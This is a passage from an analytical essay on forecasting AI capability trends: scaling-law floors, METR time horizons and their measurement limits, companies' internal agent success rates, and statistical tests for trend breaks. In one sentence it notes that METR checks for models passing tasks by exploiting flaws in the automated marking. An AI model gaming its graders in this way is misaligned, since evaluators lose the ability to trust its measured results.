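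On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens. Benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it needs, so better use of tokens can raise scores while loss stays the same. OpenAI's models have combined these two strengths in different proportions at different times.

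This explains the years before 2026 very well. For 2026, it also requires that gains from using tokens slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, and by about enough to keep the total steady. That may be less of a coincidence than it seems, because Hobbs and colleagues cited an estimate that compute for reasoning training would catch up with total training compute around 2026 and then have to grow more slowly. Companies also have to divide a limited number of researchers and computers between the two methods.

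It is also possible that capability accelerated but the index does not show it. Its estimates for recent models are uncertain by several points, nine months is a short time to detect a change in slope, and equal increases in the index may not represent equal gains in ability.

### How close pretraining may be to its limits

Sutskever's prediction has not come true in its strong form, since OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than in the three years before. There is a more careful version that the new data do not refute. In the best-known scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, loss depends on training compute C roughly as

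L = E + k·C^(−0.15)

where E is the floor and k is a constant. Ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the distance to the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes 30 percent of what is left. Shrinking gains were thus part of the theory all along. A developer who found in 2024 that the next tenfold increase brought less than the one before had not necessarily found that the law was failing.

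E determines how much further pretraining can go at an affordable cost, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate it well from the published figures. The table uses the same exponent to calculate how many times over a developer would have to multiply its effective compute under different assumptions. Effective compute is raw computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods and data.

| Assumed floor | From 0.91 (GPT-4) to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
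|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.4 | 10 times | 3 times |
| 0.6 | 82 times | 23 times |

The exponent comes from general text and may differ for code, so the numbers are only illustrative. The past losses are compatible with any of the three floors, just as past data can fit S-curves with different ceilings. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, but depending on the floor, the cost of getting there could be modest or enormous.

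Data on training compute would help explain the fall. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the 2026 models used a hundred times as much compute as GPT-4, the fall was expensive and another like it may be hard to afford. If they used ten times as much, better methods account for much of the fall.

Sutskever's point about data has also proved partly right. The supply of internet text has not grown as fast as computing power, but Patel and Han's results suggest that developers can get much more out of the text they have by selecting and cleaning it better. Those gains could run out too, and the loss figures do not rule out a later plateau.

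### What outsiders could have known

The November 2024 reports of a slowdown were about right for OpenAI's pretraining. Its ordinary base models stayed flat before the reports and for a little over a year after them. In the terms used for older technologies, this period looks like a pause that ended in a catch-up. For anyone who used base-model loss to measure what AI could do, the plateau was a measurement artifact from late 2024 onwards, because capability was rising quickly through methods other than pretraining.

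The loss figures were secret, so an outsider in early 2025 could not have established that pretraining progress was flat at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. But several useful facts were public. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o on most tests, which made a hard limit on pretraining unlikely. Reasoning models were improving fast. The Wall Street Journal had described failed training runs, a problem that can affect one company alone, as Intel's trouble with its 10 nm process did. Anyone with enough computers could also measure pretraining progress directly using open-weight models, although Ivanov's comparison did not appear until the end of November 2026.

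A forecaster with these facts could reasonably have expected capability to keep rising through 2025 and given good odds that OpenAI's pretraining would eventually recover, but could not have predicted when. Brockman described Spud only around the time of the break, and even OpenAI's staff had spent two years on training runs that they expected to work.

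## Task time horizons in 2026, a forecast of flattening and a test near its limit

While the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret, outsiders mostly followed AI progress through time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, partly because a length of time, unlike a percentage score, has no ceiling. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that growth in time horizons might already be slowing. Results from the next models did not support this, but by May the models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

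### How METR estimates a time horizon

To measure how long each task takes people, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts every task six times, a program marks the results, and staff look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the marking.

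The next step is to fit a curve for each model, which gives its chance p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

This is the educational testers' formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the logarithm of the time horizon is α/β.

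Suppose the fit gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. The horizon is then 2⁷ minutes, or 128.

| Task length for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, which here is only 26 minutes. These invented numbers are close to GPT-5's horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published them.

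The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task takes people. Models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50 percent success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. Running the same task six times therefore gives much less information than running six different tasks.

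Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The pseudonymous shash42 objected in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the straight line follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. The objection is partly right, because the curve turns modest gains in success into large multiples of time. In the example, raising α by 0.6 doubles the horizon. But METR does not use release dates to estimate horizons, so the curve cannot make the doublings come at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

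### A sigmoid through fifteen models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They used the horizons themselves, without taking logarithms, and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also tried an S-curve in its original paper and put the inflection point far in the future.

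The new curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. With horizons in minutes, those figures correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

Ge and his co-authors also offered an explanation for the slowdown. They split a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability that comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, "reasoning" is the ability that comes from training a model to work through problems, and the γ's are constants. For a model without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning adds more to a model with a better base. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth looked like one continuous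 exponential because gains from reasoning sped up just as gains from pretraining slowed, and a plateau would follow unless researchers found something else as powerful. The projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

### Why the 2025 models decided the result

Squared error in minutes gives almost no weight to early models. GPT-2's horizon was about 2 seconds, so a curve that puts it at 20 seconds is wrong by a factor of ten, but its squared error is only 0.09. A curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10 percent has a squared error of 188, about 2,000 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold miss counts almost 600 times as much as the 10 percent miss. METR's line was therefore fitted to seven years of data, while the S-curve was in effect fitted to the last year or so.

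The gap between 27 and 340 may come from very few models. An average squared error of 340 over 15 models totals about 5,100, and a single miss of 71 minutes would account for almost all of it.

The comparison also favours the S-curve because Ge and his co-authors chose its three parameters to minimise this particular error, whereas METR chose its two to minimise error in the logarithms. In the same paper, a version of the two-part model with exponential growth in both parts had an error of 2,875, eight times that of METR's exponential. That version becomes METR's curve when γ₂ is zero, so it could have done about as well on this measure if it had been fitted to minimise this error. It was instead fitted to predict successes and failures on individual tasks. A large part of the differences in error therefore comes from what each model was fitted to do, and is little evidence about the shape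 of progress.

No one could have estimated the ceiling from early data, because the lower part of an S-curve looks much the same whatever its ceiling. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic trend.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that comparing errors between fits with different aims was unfair. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, because there was too little data to hold any back. They also called the multiplication of base and reasoning an assumption that still needed validation. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. A second curve that fits the recent data is enough to show this, but it does not make a plateau likely.

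### What the next models did

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR estimated time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve must therefore have passed through roughly 100 minutes in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | Compared with a 200-minute ceiling |
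|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 0.7 times |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 0.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 3.6 times |

*The Autonomous Frontier* gives the figure for Opus 4.5, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the one for Opus 4.6. METR published the Opus 4.5 estimate seven weeks before the paper's date, but the paper's data stop one model earlier. Including that estimate would have moved the ceiling a lot. Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the paper. Its estimate is very uncertain, but even the low end of the range, 5.3 hours (318 minutes), is above 200 minutes.

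METR had switched to a larger set of tasks in the meantime, but the switch explains little of the increase. The same summary lists Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and o3 at about 2 hours, only slightly above o3's original figure.

The old exponential trend also predicted poorly. Extending a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5's horizon gives about 4 hours for February 2026, a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR was right that growth was exponential but underestimated its rate, which had been higher since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary from early 2026, put the rate at tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

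The two-part model is harder to judge, because it did not predict a plateau until the second half of 2026. It described the past fairly well, since OpenAI's ordinary base models improved very little between 2023 and early 2026 while reasoning training kept capability rising. But pretraining at OpenAI then sped up again, which a single S-curve for base ability cannot represent. The proviso about breakthroughs also makes the model impossible to refute, because anyone can attribute continued growth to a breakthrough after the fact. To test the model, a forecaster would have to define a breakthrough in advance.

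### A forecast from inside METR

Forecasters who expected growth to continue were also too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. To reach that from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, the horizon would have to double about every five and a half months. The older, long-run trend of doubling every seven months would have given 17 hours, and the more recent four-month trend about 46, so her forecast fell between the two.

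Opus 4.6 covered half the distance to the forecast within weeks. By March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra also mentioned that agents had completed projects outside the suite that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

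Her mistake was the opposite of the one in the Pennsylvania paper. Averaging old and new rates had worked well for speech recognition and solar prices, where fast progress followed a stall. Here the fast rate had already lasted about two years when she made her forecast, and it wasn't a catch-up, because no stall had come before it.

### A test with too few long tasks

METR introduced version 1.1 of its suite in early 2026, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228. The new version groups them into 79 families of similar tasks, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could create similar software tasks fast enough to keep measuring agents' true horizons.

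METR had no valid human timing for 29 percent of the tasks in version 1.1, in some cases because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian do not break this figure down by task length, but missing timings are probably most common among long tasks, because each attempt costs more and people have more chances to make mistakes.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would change the level of the trend but not its slope. ErnestScribbler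 lacked the data to test for one possible error that could affect the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the long tasks are longer than their recorded times suggest, and horizons have grown faster than they appear to have.

The suite would have too few long tasks even if the timings were perfect. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved all but five of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. As a result, the top of the range for its time horizon, 66 hours, is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of over a year of progress at tenfold growth a year. When METR added an early version of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

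### How the chart could flatten by itself

A finite set of tasks limits the time horizon it can measure, although a time horizon has no ceiling in principle. Suppose the hardest part of the suite consists of 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and faulty marking programs reject every answer to five of them. A perfect model then passes 75 percent. The log odds of 75 percent are 1.1, so if β is 0.6, the measured horizon is 1.8 doublings above 16 hours, or 57 hours. Models with true horizons of 60 hours and 6,000 hours would both be measured at about 57 hours or lower. Someone who saw the chart level off there could not tell from the chart alone that the models were still improving.

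If every task works properly and a model passes them all, the results put no upper limit on its time horizon. The published figure then depends on regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. METR corrected a mistake in its regularization in March 2026. Such fitting choices have little effect on estimates in the middle of the scale but can determine those near the top.

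A chart can also go flat because no one adds new results to it. After May, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian describe the series as ending with Mythos. A graph of the longest published horizon would therefore show no progress for half a year, even though the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many other tests, kept rising over those months. Telephone speech recognition had a similar gap, because official tests stopped in the years when progress seemed slowest.

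### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. They had added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended.

This is the same rate as the commentary reported at the start of the year, so the slowdown its author expected had not shown up. It also counts against the plateau that the two-part model projected for the second half of 2026. But a doubling time is an average over the whole period of the fit, so a slowdown in the last few months would barely change it.

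Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks than to coding or mathematics, because a program cannot quickly check whether a research direction was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

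These results support the view that progress is uneven. They are weak evidence that judgment has stalled, because a count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces its first useful one, even if its designs are improving. Saturation causes the same problem at the top of a scale, where scores can't rise any further. Scoring each design on a graded scale would show improvement sooner.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

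METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then estimated the shape of the curve linking difficulty to human time from the data instead of assuming a straight line. For tasks left out of the fit, their versions predicted success better than METR's approach by all twelve measures they used.

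The curve is close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects models from around GPT-4's time, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all the methods give nearly the same result.

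Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability without converting it into time. Once rescaled, the plot was almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore show the growth in ability well, but in partly misleading units.

A forecaster cannot assume that the link between task time and difficulty stays straight. No one knows how steeply difficulty rises between one-day and one-month tasks. If it rises steeply, time horizons will grow more slowly even if ability keeps growing at its old pace, which will look just like a plateau. If it hardly rises, horizons will grow much faster. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect either a steep stretch or a flat one, and recommend checking the link whenever METR adds longer tasks.

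The link also varies between kinds of work. It was weak when METR tried the method on questions about videos. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, concludes that a horizon summarises results on one benchmark and is not a fixed property of the model. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a linear relation to METR's tasks and uses it to estimate how long people would need on benchmarks without exact timings. Those estimates will be wrong if the relation stops being linear outside METR's range.

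### Horizons on real work

On 18 November OpenAI published data on how well coding agents do the work its researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

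The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures overturn the usual forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares 80 percent horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from capability scores. The estimate for the best model of 1 September is 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures must be about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares each company's data with the estimate for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. When he compares the data with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

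If he is right about the growth rate, the slope of METR's chart is misleading for the work that matters most to forecasts of AI research. The consequences are much milder if he is right only about the level. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's latest rate, agents working in companies would be about 18 months behind the chart but improving just as fast.

Much of the difference in level is unsurprising. METR has long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messy tasks or when people judge the whole result. METR also times people who are new to the problem. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need half an hour for work that takes a contractor two hours, so the same work counts as a shorter task at OpenAI.

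Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. This could greatly shorten the 80 percent horizon. If 10 percent of tasks at every length were impossible, because the instructions were wrong or the idea did not work, the invented model with a 128-minute horizon would have to succeed on 89 percent of the possible tasks to succeed on 80 percent of them all. Its 50 percent horizon would fall from 128 minutes to 99, but its 80 percent horizon would fall from 26 minutes to 12. If 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon.

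OpenAI's figures fit this pattern to some extent. A success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50 percent horizon of a couple of hours, about ten times the 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the ratio was between five and six. Success on OpenAI's tasks therefore declines more gradually with length, as it would if many failures had nothing to do with length. Impossible tasks could cause this, but so could careless mistakes on short tasks. The cause may not matter to an employer who needs reliable work, but it matters to a forecaster, because better models can avoid careless mistakes but cannot make an unworkable experiment succeed.

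Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain why the ratios are about four times larger when Naam uses the industry's best model, but not the remaining factor of 33 or 41, which comes from comparing like with like. The public cannot check how Anthropic's agents perform on real work because the company has not released comparable data. METR examined internal data and found that Anthropic's models were speeding up AI progress, but Naam complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

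Critics also questioned the use of a capability index to estimate horizons. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours comes from converting index scores into METR's units rather than from measurement, and it is well beyond the range in which METR considered its own version 1.1 results reliable. If long tasks are harder than the straight-line relation implies, the true benchmark horizon is shorter and the gap is smaller.

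The slower growth is the most important part of Naam's case and has the least data behind it. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have slightly more than doubled between June and October, so the comparison depends on whether one company's internal figure rose that much in four months. The work was also changing. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents as taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, success rates on tasks of any given length will rise more slowly than ability, just as protein-prediction scores lagged behind ability when the proteins became harder. OpenAI could test this by giving its June agents a sample of October's tasks.

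## How extrapolation methods detect breaks and forecast through them

The dispute over OpenAI's internal time horizons depends on a few months of data, which may continue an old trend or begin a new one. Statisticians have tests for this kind of question, and forecasters have several rules for extending a series that may just have broken. An invented index can show how they work. It starts at 0, and its gains over the next twelve quarters are

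2, 0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 1

The average gain is 1 a quarter, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is also 1. The index then stays at 12 for four quarters.

### Testing for a break

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares one description of a whole series with separate descriptions of its two parts. The analyst first uses a single average for all sixteen gains and adds up the squared misses, which gives S₁. Then the analyst uses one average before a chosen date and another after it, which gives a smaller sum, S₂. The test statistic is

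F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

where n is the number of observations and k is the number of quantities estimated for each part, here just one. For the index, S₁ is 15 and S₂ is 12, so F is 3 / (12/14) = 3.5. Chance alone produces a value above 4.6 about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual standard a flat year after three years of growth is not a detectable break. (The test uses gains because a shock to the level of an index stays in all later levels, and lines fitted to levels can seem to break where nothing has changed.)

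*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) lists the Chow test among methods for a known break date. The date should come from outside the data, such as the release date of a new kind of model. Someone who picks the date because the series looks flat after it will find too many breaks.

The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding breaks at unknown dates. It tries every possible date and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. It can also look for several breaks, which divide a series into stretches that each have a stable relationship (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007). The analyst can then test whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it.

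On the index, this search puts the break after the tenth quarter, two quarters too early. A break after the fourth quarter fits exactly as well as one after the twelfth, the true date, because the first year happened to be a good one. F is 3.9 at the best date, which would just pass the large-sample threshold of 3.8 for a single date chosen in advance. Searching many dates makes a high F more likely by chance, so the threshold here is about 8.6. Real breakpoints can be just as hard to date. METR's original paper separated models released from 2024 onwards from earlier ones, and a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* thought the breakpoint could reasonably be as late as mid-2024.

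Another approach is to choose between a straight and a broken trend with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln n

S is the sum of squared errors, p is the number of parameters, and a lower value is better. Allowing a break lowers the first term by 3.9 for the index, while each extra parameter adds ln 16, or 2.8. The model with a break therefore has the lower value if the second average is its only extra parameter. If the date of the break also counts as a parameter, the total increase is 5.5 and the unbroken trend has the lower value. The date should count because it was estimated from the data, but a result that depends on this choice is weak evidence either way.

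### What four flat quarters are worth

A test with a 5 percent threshold gives a yes or no answer, but a forecaster needs a probability. Suppose that before the flat year, the forecaster gave a 10 percent chance that the index was about to stop rising. The expected gain per quarter was 0 if it had stopped and 1 if it had not. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, a gain of exactly 0 in one quarter is e^½, or about 1.65, times as likely if the index had stopped as if it had not. Four such quarters in a row are e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

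The prior odds of a stop were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 7.4 gives 0.82 to 1, a probability of 45 percent.

| Flat quarters | Likelihood ratio | Probability that growth has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 6 | 20 | 69% |
| 8 | 55 | 86% |

For a given number of quarters n, the likelihood ratio depends only on the total gain G and equals e^(n/2 − G). A total gain of 2 over the four quarters would have made the ratio 1 and left the probability at 10 percent.

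Noise as large as the expected gain is realistic for technology. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the yearly costs of 53 technologies and found that noise was typically about 0.02 plus three quarters of the annual rate of improvement, both measured in logarithms. A technology whose cost falls about 10 percent a year therefore has noise of about 10 percent. When expected gain and noise are equal, one period in six brings no progress even if the underlying trend hasn't changed, and four periods in a row bring no net progress about 2 percent of the time. Someone who follows forty independent measures should expect about one such false plateau.

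Farmer and Lafond also found that a bad year tends to follow a bad year, so four flat quarters in a row provide less information than four independent readings would. With the amount of carry-over that best matched their forecast errors, the likelihood ratio for the four flat quarters drops from 7.4 to about 3.5, and the probability of a stop drops from 45 to 28 percent.

The update also doesn't identify the kind of plateau. A pause, a lasting slowdown and a measurement artifact would all produce the same flat readings, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. If the forecaster divided the original 10 percent equally among the three, each now has a probability of 15 percent, and the other 55 percent is the probability that the flat readings are bad luck. More flat readings distinguish a pause from a lasting slowdown only after enough time has passed for most pauses to have ended.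 If half of the remaining pauses end each year, each further flat year halves the odds of a pause relative to a lasting slowdown.

### Eight curves and four measures of AI

Break tests show whether a bent line describes the past better than a straight one. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test.

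The eight curves were a straight line, two separate lines for models with and without reasoning training, a piecewise line, with any breakpoint selected by BIC, and five curves that bend upwards. The steepest of these five, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch AI tested each curve with expanding-window validation. It fitted the curve to the earliest data, measured the error on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used errors over the six months after the fitted data. This test is stricter than the one used for the sigmoid forecast of time horizons, which measured error on the same fifteen models used to fit the curve.

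Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved faster. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate. Its main conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that interpolated between record-setting models so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

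WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. On this test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike the conditions recent reinforcement learning has focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

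Five of the eight curves could only bend upwards and none was an S-curve, so the comparison is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but it was not designed to detect the start of a plateau. The two-line model also depends on knowing which AI models belong to which group. It would have been little use in September 2024, when the second group had one member.

All such fits can mislead when the series follows whichever model is best at the time. As nostalgebraist pointed out about OpenAI and Anthropic, a break in the industry's trend can come from a single company. The trend can also break without any company changing speed. If one company gains 1 point a quarter and another starts lower but gains 2, the series bends upwards when the second overtakes the first.

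The invented index could have gone flat in a similar way. Suppose the leading company stopped at 12 for good, while a rival at 8 kept gaining 1 point a quarter. The record would stay at 12 for four quarters and then rise at the old rate. The leader's permanent stop would look like a temporary pause in the industry, but fitting a separate trend to each company would reveal the stop immediately.

### A random walk with drift

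A forecaster must decide how to treat past shocks. A regression line treats each one as temporary, so a series that has fallen below the line is expected to return to it. A line fitted to the first twelve levels of the index forecasts a level of 23.7 two years after the flat year, which assumes that the index makes up nearly all the growth it missed.

Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

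yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the average change per period (the drift), and n is a random shock with variance σ². Each period starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks last. After τ more periods,

yₜ₊τ = yₜ + μτ + (the sum of τ new shocks)

The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it from the last m changes. Their average is the total change divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last levels. The forecast is yₜ plus τ times this estimate.

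The error in the forecast has two sources. The new shocks are independent, so the variance of their sum is τσ². The estimated drift has variance σ²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²σ²/m. Past and future shocks are unrelated, so the two variances add:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first part is larger when the horizon is short compared with the length of the data, and the two are equal when τ = m. At longer horizons, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend.

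Averaging all sixteen of the index's quarterly gains gives a drift of 0.75 per quarter and a forecast that the index will reach 18 in eight quarters. The forecast's variance is 8 + 64/16 = 12, so its standard deviation is about 3.5. Two standard deviations on either side gives a range of 11 to 25, which includes both a permanent stop and a full catch-up.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from each point in the past. They estimated the drift and noise from the previous five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Letting each year's change include 0.63 of the previous year's shock removed most of the discrepancy. They chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, but direct estimates from individual technologies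 averaged only about 0.25, so the true carry-over is uncertain.

These histories include structural breaks, so the errors reflect their effects. Farmer and Lafond judged that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, which also suggests that most drifts were fairly stable. An earlier stall still affects the forecast by increasing the estimated noise. They expected solar module prices to keep falling about 10 percent a year from 2013, but allowed a roughly 5 percent chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013, partly because of the large departure from trend in the early 2000s.

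This record somewhat overstates how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their full histories, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster does not know in advance which technologies those will be. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than 11 years ahead, though few series were long enough to show this.

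### Damping the trend, or choosing a window

A damped trend builds a slowdown into the forecast. Each future step is a fixed fraction φ of the step before:

forecast = y + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^τ)

With a starting slope b of 0.75 and φ = 0.9, the index reaches 15.8 in eight quarters and never passes 18.75. With φ = 0.8, it reaches 14.5 in eight quarters, and sixteen noisy observations are hardly enough to tell the two values apart. Damping is a reasonable hedge if the forecaster suspects a slowdown but can't date it. But if the trend continues, damping the forecast every year produces repeated errors in the same direction, as happened with United Nations projections of birth rates.

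Alternatively, the forecaster can keep the random walk and change how much past data they use to estimate it. Pesaran and Timmermann show that it is often better to include some data from before the break than to use only data from after it. Older data bias the estimate towards a trend that has ended, but they also reduce its variance. Including them helps most when the break is small, when the noise grew at the break, or when few observations have followed the break, as is always the case with a recent plateau.

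Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give the exact trade-off for a random walk whose drift has changed. For a window of W observations, B of them after the break, the expected squared error one step ahead is

1 + λ²·((W − B)/W)² + 1/W

in units of the noise variance. λ is the change in drift divided by the noise. The three terms come from the next shock, the bias from old data and the uncertainty of the estimate. For the index, B = 4, and the full sixteen-quarter window beats the last four quarters whenever λ is below 0.58. If growth had slowed from 1 to 0.5 a quarter, the forecaster would do better to ignore the break.

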